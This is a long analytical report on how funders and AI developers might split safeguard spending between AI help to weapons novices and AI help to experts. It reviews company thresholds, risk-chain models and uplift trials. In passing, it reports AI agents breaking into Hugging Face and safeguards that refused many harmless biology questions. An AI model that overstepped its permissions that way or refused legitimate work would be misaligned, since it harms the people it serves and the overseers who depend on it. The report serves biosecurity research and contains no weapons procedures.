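# Dividing effort between novice-focused and expert-focused safeguards against AI weapons misuse

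## The two channels and the safeguards aimed at each

AI developers, governments and biosecurity researchers worry that AI systems could help both novices and experts make chemical and biological weapons. Novices have little scientific training and could not make such a weapon on their own, but might manage it with a capable assistant. Experts could already do much of the work and might go faster or further with AI. Safeguards that stop a novice may do little against a team with doctorates and a laboratory, and safeguards strong enough to stop that team tend to cost more and hinder more honest scientists. Funders have to decide how much to spend on safeguards against each group, but nobody yet knows which group AI makes more dangerous.

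Most of the published evidence concerns biology. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it emphasizes biology because a biological attack could spread far beyond its first target and because progress in biotechnology has already lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect the public.

### Uplift, novices and experts

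Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from AI help. Its size depends on what the person is assumed to have without that help. In its trials, Anthropic compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, since an attacker would otherwise turn to the internet. For one of the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests a different baseline, a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. A model can therefore show large uplift against one baseline and much less against another, such as the AI tools that anyone can already use.

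A novice has at most basic scientific training and no specialist laboratory experience. An expert is a person or team with specialist training relevant to the weapon. The novice channel is the part of AI-related weapons risk that comes from AI helping novices, and the expert channel is the part that comes from AI helping experts.

The size of a channel depends on more than uplift. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. AI's contribution is the difference between that product with AI and without it. Novices are numerous and start with a very low chance of success, while the few experts start with a higher chance and may be capable of worse attacks, so even a small uplift among experts could matter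 a great deal.

People do not fall neatly into the two groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes something closer to a gradient. People with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Yet a biology student is a novice under the definition above. Experts in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and they fit neither definition well. A chemist who turns to biology, for example, has far more than basic training, but not in the relevant subject. Specialists in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

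Teams are also hard to classify. Several students who pool their skills can do what none of them could do alone, and Chan and colleagues point out that organised groups can turn better information into practical capacity in a way that lone actors cannot. They expect state programmes to gain less in relative terms because their baseline is already high, but allow that a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms. Anyone estimating the two channels has to assign the student team and the chemist to one or the other, and moving them changes both estimates.

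Members of both groups already try to use AI in worrying ways. In September 2026, Google reported that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). In the same week, Anthropic published five case studies of people who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the users it blocked were scientists. The attempts these companies noticed give little indication of how many others went unnoticed or how likely any of them was to succeed. The scientists' cases were also ambiguous, since the same work can lead to a vaccine.

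### Where the distinction came from

The contrast between the two channels draws heavily on *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), in which Jonas Sandbrink, then a biosecurity researcher at the University of Oxford, distinguished two classes of AI tool. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from ordinary text and can explain, advise and instruct. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help researchers design proteins or other biological agents.

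Sandbrink argued that language models mainly lower the barriers to misuse, because they make existing knowledge easier to get and apply. They may also make biological weapons seem more attainable than they are, and so tempt more people to try. Design tools raise the ceiling of harm, because they could let sophisticated groups and states create agents worse than any known today. The difference is sharper in biology than in chemistry, because chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, which limits the harm they can do.

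This distinction differs somewhat from a split between novices and experts. Sandbrink expected language models to help actors at every level, including state programmes, and design tools to matter most, though not only, for the best-resourced actors. He also warned that combining the two could put very dangerous capabilities within reach of many people. Still, the paper gave policy discussions two lasting ideas, wider access and a higher ceiling, which roughly correspond to the two channels.

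General-purpose models have since weakened the contrast, because one model can now help a beginner with the basics and a specialist with design. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, the company's general flagship. OpenAI added no biological training data and changed only which questions the model answers and who may use it. Chan and colleagues report that general models now act as agents that plan a project, call on specialised tools and use the results, and that Claude has designed new proteins on its own that later worked in laboratory tests.

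Control of the tools is still divided as it was in 2023. A handful of wealthy companies build the leading general models, while specialised biological tools come from many developers. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the tools examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. A safeguard inside a commercial chatbot has no effect on those tools.

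### How company thresholds treat the two channels

Developers of the most capable models publish thresholds, descriptions of dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds correspond fairly closely to the two channels.

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns existing weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. In the current version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing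 such weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic introduced the current CB-2 wording on May 26, 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text covered helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support, and Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. In the ordinary sense of the words, though, replacing a world-leading specialist is a higher bar than helping a competent team. A model that made such a team much faster without replacing anyone might have met the old description but not the new one.

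OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. It requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level. For biology and chemistry, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical means that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human involvement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level is vague, since it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. This matters for the size of the novice channel, because the number of people who could succeed differs by a factor of ten thousand between the two readings. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but in late October it was still applying the April 2025 version, as Help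 Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows.

By late 2026 both companies treated the novice threshold as reached and the expert threshold as not reached. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, ASL-3, as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it could no longer rule out uplift to people with basic scientific backgrounds. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in mid-2026, gentic.news reports that Anthropic judged CB-1 met and CB-2 not met, and added protections for both. OpenAI classified GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology and chemistry. Infobae reports that the model passed the indicative marks for High on three of four tests after OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, since safety training might hide some of the model's ability.

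The expert channel is not necessarily small, because CB-2 sits near the top of it and a model well below that threshold can be of real use to specialists. *CB Threat Models*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's assessments, records that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview could save even experts substantial time, although the threshold that Anthropic thought it had probably crossed was CB-1. The thresholds also don't provide a common measure across companies. Anterola and colleagues found that companies set them ad hoc and with little justification, and that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to support a shared numerical minimum.

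### Three kinds of safeguard

Novice-focused safeguards mainly reduce risk from novices, expert-focused safeguards mainly reduce risk from experts, and cross-cutting safeguards reduce risk from both. The placements below are judgements about each measure's main effect, and most measures also have some effect on the other group.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Novice-focused | Filters that block a narrow class of answers about known weapons; protection of model weights against opportunistic theft |
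| Expert-focused | Limits on a wide range of advanced research questions; security that can keep model weights from well-resourced thieves; review and controlled release of biological design tools |
| Cross-cutting | Screening of orders for synthetic genetic material; monitoring of accounts for signs of misuse; vaccines, disease surveillance and other preparedness |

Narrow filters count as novice-focused because specialists already know much of what the filters block. Wide limits also stop novices, but the additional questions they block would come mostly from people with training. Anthropic has moved toward wide limits. In its September 2026 report, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), the company said it had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because those models fell well short of helping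 a sophisticated user. It could no longer give that assurance for newer models, so it restricted a wide range of dual-use questions, whose answers serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

Security for model weights can be a novice-focused or an expert-focused safeguard, depending on its strength. For CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft. For CB-2, it recommends a standard that would hold against well-staffed and well-funded attackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations alone.

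Screening of genetic orders applies to both channels, although Sandbrink lists it among the remedies for design tools. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes physical material, whoever made the design. Preparedness takes effect later and also covers both channels, since a good defence limits the harm from any attacker. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes an OpenAI programme that gives trusted developers access to the company's models to build defences against biological threats.

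Trusted access is hard to assign to either the novice or the expert channel. Under such a programme, the developer checks who a user is before relaxing the model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run one, according to The Irish Times in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). To get access to GPT-Rosalind-6, an organisation must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use and proper control over who logs in. Its scientists then meet fewer refusals. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 declined 9.4% of questions, while GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights, declined 29.2%.

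Compared with releasing the less restricted model to everyone, trusted access keeps out novices and also experts who have no approved employer. Compared with releasing it to no one, trusted access adds some risk from experts. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get around verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards in the model less effective against them. If ordinary filters already hold back most novices, trusted access belongs on the expert-focused side, but it may not cover every expert.

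### Who divides the effort, and what it costs

Three kinds of organisation make these choices. AI developers decide what their models refuse, whom they vet and what they test. Governments test models through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, can require the screening of genetic orders, and run the intelligence and police work that Sandbrink recommends against sophisticated actors. Governments also know more than companies do about the plans of hostile groups. Funders pay for research that neither developers nor governments would do alone or quickly. One example is a laboratory study of whether AI helps non-experts, which Anthropic co-sponsors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit.

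Testing models for dangerous capabilities takes money and staff time, especially in biology. In a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for developers, said that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments.

Safeguards also use computing power, since every filter and monitor is a model that has to run. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That system does not target weapons in particular, but the figure gives an idea of the scale.

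Safeguards also refuse requests from legitimate users, which is a less visible drawback. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them fell on harmless questions, but kept the bar on dual-use work. Expert-focused limits probably obstruct legitimate users more than novice-focused ones do, because a dangerous specialist's questions look much like those of the many honest specialists, while few honest people need the answers that a narrow novice-focused filter withholds.

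The choice can be modelled as one decision-maker dividing a fixed budget. This is a simplification, since no single office controls all of this spending and a refused request is hard to convert into dollars, but a company's safety team or a foundation's biosecurity programme faces a similar problem on its own scale. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to novice-focused safeguards, so that 1 − x goes to expert-focused ones. Cross-cutting safeguards can be added later as a third share. The question is what x should be when nobody knows how large either channel is.

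## Estimating how much risk comes from novices and from experts

Any choice of x depends on how much risk one thinks comes from novices and how much from experts. There have been too few attacks to measure either risk directly, so researchers break the risk into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates. Their results differ widely, mostly because of a few assumptions that are hard to test.

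### Four factors in each channel

The expected yearly loss from a group of possible attackers is the product of four factors: the number of people or teams with the basic means to try, the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt causes. Anterola and colleagues combine the first two into attempts per year, but keeping them separate is useful because AI might tempt more people to try, as Sandbrink warned, as well as make each attempt more likely to succeed.

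Many weak attackers and a few strong ones can produce the same total. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the means to try | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each tries in a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Deaths if it succeeds | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |

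In this example, novices make one attempt a year and almost always fail. Expert teams make one attempt a century, but it has a fair chance of working and does more damage.

Now suppose a new AI model triples novices' chance of success and doubles experts'. Expected deaths rise by 200 a year from novices and by 100 a year from experts. These increases are the sizes of the two channels, so the novice channel is twice as large as the expert one, even though the two groups were equally dangerous before. If the model also let successful experts do twice as much harm, expected deaths from experts would reach 400 a year, an increase of 300, and the expert channel would be larger.

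The factors also affect one another. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who chooses a more dangerous weapon. The weapon may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success, and it may provoke a stronger public health response, which lowers the harm. An analyst who raises one factor and holds the rest fixed can therefore overstate the change in risk.

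The same paper compares each attack scenario with and without AI, much as Anterola and colleagues do. The data needed to quantify this comparison don't exist, so analysts rely on expert judgement.

### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether the many attackers with few resources or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They answered with a simple model of the chain of steps from the intent to do harm to a biological event.

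Each actor in the model, whether a person, a group or a government, has a strength that represents its skill, money, staff and anything else that helps it succeed. Strength follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and the number of actors falls steeply as strength increases. With an exponent of 2, for example, actors who are twice as strong are a quarter as common.

An actor has to pass N steps, and the chance of passing each one follows an S-shaped curve. Actors far too weak for the step nearly always fail and actors far stronger than it requires nearly always pass, with a steep climb in between. A standard curve of this shape is

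chance of passing a step = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(s − d)))

where s is the actor's strength, d is the difficulty of the step and g sets how sharply the chance rises. An actor whose strength equals the difficulty passes half the time. Sandberg and Nelson treat the steps as independent, so if there are N equally difficult steps, the chance of completing the chain is this number raised to the power N. Multiplying it by the number of actors at each level of strength gives the expected successes from that level.

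According to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, the perpetrator of a biological event would probably be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps needed to cause an event falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

A version with two kinds of actor shows why. Suppose 100,000 weak actors pass each step 10% of the time and 10 strong teams pass each step 90% of the time. These numbers are also invented, and the table assumes that every actor makes an attempt.

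| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong teams | Strong teams' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 98% |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 | 86% |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 | 40% |
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 | 7% |

Weak actors outnumber strong teams by 10,000 to one. Strong teams are nine times as likely to pass each step, so their advantage multiplies by nine with every step. It is 6,561 after four steps, which is too small to offset the difference in numbers, and 59,049 after five. Going from five steps to four therefore makes weak actors the more likely source of a success, even though nobody has become stronger.

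In this model, AI could either do a whole step for the user, which shortens the chain, or make each step easier. In 2024 *Towards Risk Analysis* judged that AI tools could not yet reliably do a whole step, but that was before general models began to work as agents that plan and run parts of a project. If AI made each step easier and doubled the weak actors' chance at every one of six steps, from 10% to 20%, their expected successes would rise 64-fold, from 0.1 to 6.4. If it raised the strong teams' chance from 90% to 95%, their expected successes would rise from 5.3 to about 7.4. With both changes, strong teams would still be the more likely source of an event, but weak actors would account for most of the increase.

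The gain is much smaller if AI helps with only some of the steps. Doubling the chance of success at three of the six steps would multiply the weak actors' successes by eight, to 0.8. So the gain depends as much on which steps AI helps with, and whether they were hard to begin with, as on how much it helps.

Sandberg and Nelson's results concern who is likely to cause an event, but a budget must also account for how much harm each kind of event would do. Their model starts with actors who already intend harm, so anyone using it to compare the two channels still needs to estimate how many novices and how many experts have that intent. An actor's strength also isn't quite the same as their training, since a disgruntled postdoctoral researcher, one of the figures in the paper's full title, is an expert with few resources.

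### Montague's objection: one very hard step

The abstract's third result is that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor, so one sufficiently hard step has the same effect as many moderate ones. Suppose the 100,000 weak actors each had a one-in-a-million chance of passing a single hard step and found everything else trivial. They would produce 0.1 expected successes, while ten strong teams that each passed the hard step half the time would produce five.

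Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security built a theory on this possibility in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, but he reverses Sandberg and Nelson's argument. He says they argued that biohackers and disgruntled graduate students, as a class, pose most of the danger. In their abstract, they expect a powerful perpetrator, with weaker actors becoming more prominent when steps disappear. Montague presents his argument as overturning their conclusion, but it mostly adds another reason for it.

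His theory concerns engineered agents that could spread over large areas and that defenders have not met before. He argues that one step in developing such an agent is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it, and that developers would have to repeat it every time they changed the design. Better AI would not remove this obstacle, because the step requires real-world data that computation cannot supply. In his view, only a very well-funded organisation intent on harm could complete it.

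Montague expects states mostly to stay away, since they have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideologically motivated organisations that are rich enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice. He concludes that restricting access to biotechnology tools adds little security, because any organisation able to afford the hard step could also get around the restrictions. He thinks governments should concentrate on intelligence work to detect large development efforts. A funder who accepted all of this would spend very little on novice-focused safeguards.

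There are two reasons not to go that far. First, the size of the hard step is Montague's own judgement, which he argues from general features of biology rather than measurements. Second, his conclusion doesn't cover known agents. He considers these less dangerous because doctors and officials already understand them, but he accepts that they can still do harm. He also allows that attacks on agriculture may be easier. In terms of Anthropic's thresholds, his argument is about the new weapons of CB-2. Even if it is correct, novices with known weapons, the concern of CB-1, could still be a serious danger.

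### Lone attackers, organised groups and states

The argument that most of the risk comes from poorly resourced attackers starts with motive. States have often preferred biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, because a contagious one could reach their own population, and a government that built a contagious weapon would probably hesitate to use it. Terrorists and angry individuals may not hesitate. On this view, many people would cause a catastrophe if they could, and biological terrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective because attackers lacked the technology. Most of the risk added by AI, or by anything else that makes the technology easier to get, would then come from these people.

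State restraint has limits, though. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes a Soviet programme that developed agents more virulent and harder to treat than natural ones. It finds no evidence that any state programme tried directly to make a weapon that could threaten humanity's survival, but suggests that deterrence could give states a reason to try if the international ban on biological weapons broke down. The claim about terrorists is also uncertain, because nobody has counted the people who lack only the means.

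Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, gives the most detailed numbers in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He estimates the risk that an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He divides the four factors into six parameters: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

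He then supposed that future AI systems help with planning an attack and raise by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who could make such a virus. Without further safeguards, he estimated, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their median estimates had the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

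In Righetti's table, AI doubles the share of laboratory biology PhDs who could make a virus, from about 20% to 40%. The share rises from about 1% to 11% among bachelor's graduates, who are novices under the definition used here. There are about 20 million of these graduates and only about 150,000 of the PhDs, so nearly all of the newly capable people in his scenario are novices. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the rate at which the graduates try, while the PhDs' rate stays the same. The rounded entries do not multiply out to his published totals, so they can't be used to calculate each group's exact contribution.

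That is partly because his scenario starts by assuming a large gain for people with a bachelor's degree. Starting with a large gain for specialists would have made their share bigger. Righetti also considers AI that helps to identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, which is closer to raising the maximum possible harm than to widening access. Including it raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, a larger increase than the one from teaching and planning. The ranges are also very wide. Even if his whole method is accepted, the 90% interval around the 14,000 runs from about 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250.

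These figures leave out states and larger groups. Righetti says that state misuse, among other threats, needs separate analysis. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, the co-author of the risk chain model, see the same gap across the field. Quoted in Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics but think it focuses too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", which leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They add that tests for one kind of weapon reveal little about others, because chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread all involve different technical work, and an AI model's ability to help with one may not carry over to another.

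Hersman and Nelson's objection is mainly a warning about the evidence, not a claim that lone attackers are harmless. If researchers have studied one kind of attacker much more closely than the rest, they will have produced a larger number of alarming estimates for that kind, whatever the true balance of risk. The lack of a similar estimate for state programmes does not mean that the risk from them is low.

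Mauroni himself doubts both channels. He thinks an angry loner with a high school education would probably fail, might well give himself away, and could much more easily buy a gun. He sees little reason for states that want biological weapons to turn to AI for new agents, since they can use ones they already know. He challenges anyone to name a terrorist group that now has such ambitions. He would rather governments spend on intelligence and on preparing for natural pandemics.

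The point about guns is a good reason to expect few attempts, but Righetti already allows for this. In his baseline, only about 0.03 in every million bachelor's graduates try in a given year, or roughly one attempt every two years among 20 million people if all of them had the skill. Most of the people he worries about are also not school-leavers. Mauroni's doubts about states are harder to assess from public sources, because a government using AI in a secret weapons programme would not announce it. According to *Towards Risk Analysis*, the US government assesses that North Korea and Russia have active biological weapons programmes. Even a small gain from AI in those programmes could matter.

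### Why the historical record settles little

*Towards Risk Analysis* lists three attacks or attempts outside state programmes. In 1984 followers of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in the United States. In 1993 the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan tried and failed to carry out a biological attack. In 2001 someone posted letters containing a biological agent to targets in the United States, and the FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. None of these perpetrators fits the description of a solitary novice, but three cases cannot establish how common solitary novices would be if the work became easier.

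People who work with the technology often find the scarcity of past misuse reassuring. In a Swiss project on the misuse of life science research, described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, most participants rated the risk as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had been around for years and that the 2001 anthrax letters were the only large-scale misuse. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* says it is a myth that amateur biologists offer terrorists useful knowledge and equipment. It traces predictions of the home laboratory back to 2003, and forecasts of garage-made weapons have long been wrong.

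Still, the fact that no lone attacker has caused an epidemic is weak evidence about the yearly risk, because rare events can go decades without happening. If the yearly chance is 0.15%, as in Righetti's baseline, the chance of fifty years without such an epidemic is about 93%. If the yearly chance had been 1% all along, which is nearly seven times as high and roughly the level he expects with AI's help, the chance would still be about 60%.

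Past technology also limited who appears in the record. A person who wanted to make a biological weapon in 1990 but could not get started left no trace, so the known cases come from the few who had enough skill, money or access to make progress. Ten willing attackers with a one-in-100 chance of success each would produce an average of 0.1 successful attacks, and so would 10,000 willing attackers with a one-in-100,000 chance each. If AI raised everyone's chance to one in 50, the average would rise to 0.2 in the first case and 200 in the second. Failed attempts might help to distinguish the two cases, but only if they were discovered, and most of the people who gave up early would have left nothing to discover.

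The record of states is misleading for a different reason. States used biological weapons in both world wars, and Japan caused an epidemic in China, but such use has been rare compared with the effort states have put into large weapons programmes. Counting attacks therefore gives little idea of what a state could do, and a change of government or a major war could quickly alter its willingness to attack. Accidental release is also a danger, even if a state never decides to attack.

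Of the four factors, willingness to attack is the hardest to study in advance because would-be attackers hide it. The chance of success is easier to study, at least for parts of the work, because researchers can give volunteers harmless tasks, with and without AI, and compare how far they get.

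## What trials and forecasts show about each channel

The largest experiment of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks. Half of the participants had help from AI models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment with experts. Most of the evidence about experts comes from small exercises on paper that AI developers ran themselves.

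### The laboratory trial with novices

None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they fit the definition of a novice used here. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers about biology.

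Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory with low-risk materials. They received goals but no instructions and had nobody to ask. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

Three of the trial's five tasks formed a core sequence that models how someone would build a virus, and the main measure was the share of participants who completed all three. The single-task rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial.

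| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

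Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1 (no effect), but the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned in advance.

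The AI group also got further on the tasks they did not finish. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This could matter for real attackers, who would not have to stop after eight weeks, but it could matter little if people who get further still fail at the end.

In the risk chain model described earlier, gains at each step multiply. A 1.42-fold gain at each of three independent tasks would make completing all three about 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the whole core sequence is much lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The tasks were clearly not independent, since the rates in the table imply that about 1% of the internet group would then have completed all three, and 6.6% did. Some people probably did well at everything, and participants also had to succeed at one core task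 before they could start another. Multiplying step-by-step gains would probably overstate the novice channel if real attackers vary in the same way.

The trial also bears on the 10-point gain for science graduates in the scenario of Righetti, a senior author on the trial. The mid-2025 models produced no measurable gain on the core sequence, which was easier than making the kind of virus he had in mind. But the upper end of the interval is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%, so a 10-point gain remains possible even for those models.

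The trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. It may also have understated what AI could do, because participants had only a four-hour course in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check.

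Hong and colleagues also used that task to test whether people with more biology experience gained more from AI, as Chan and colleagues' gradient would predict. They found no clear difference. Since nobody in the trial had much experience, this is weak evidence about the gradient and no evidence about specialists.

### Novices working on a computer

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science and answered many written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task either with or without AI. The questions came from eight sets of difficult biology problems,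 and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but they label the 95% interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from roughly 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The comparison suggests that a novice with AI can answer some questions better than a hurried specialist without it, but it doesn't show how much AI would have helped the specialist.

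The models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The large gain also vanished on one long task for which the researchers had given everyone the key published paper, with the internet group scoring 58% and the AI group 53%. This suggests that much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding and understanding the right information. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

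Both studies used models of the same generation, some of them identical, so differences in model quality cannot explain why AI helped so much more on a computer. The studies tested different kinds of work. A written answer is right or wrong once submitted, but a laboratory result also depends on choosing materials, handling them properly and noticing when something has gone wrong. Estimating the novice channel requires knowing which of these held the laboratory novices back, because better models would fix some of them and not others.

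### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down, such as manual dexterity or the ability to notice when a sample looks wrong. If novices lack this skill and a chatbot cannot supply it, AI will help them little in a laboratory, however much other information it provides. If they mostly need correct advice, their chances of success should improve as models do.

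Hong and colleagues' results give some support to sceptics of novice uplift. Participants received all the materials, but more than nine in ten failed to complete the core sequence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the researchers suggest that people may learn laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

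Scientists at SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, then looked at what the models had advised. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) uses the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to study one task that began with a choice made entirely on the computer.

Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials for this task, 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which would put the success rate among people with a sound plan at 21% and suggest that most of the difficulty lay in the handling. But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, of which only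 some were right.

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the highest possible success rate at the bench. People who settled on the right plan may also have been better at everything else, so the others might not have reached 41% even with perfect advice. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed. In this one task, wrong advice accounts for a good part of the failures and poor handling for another part.

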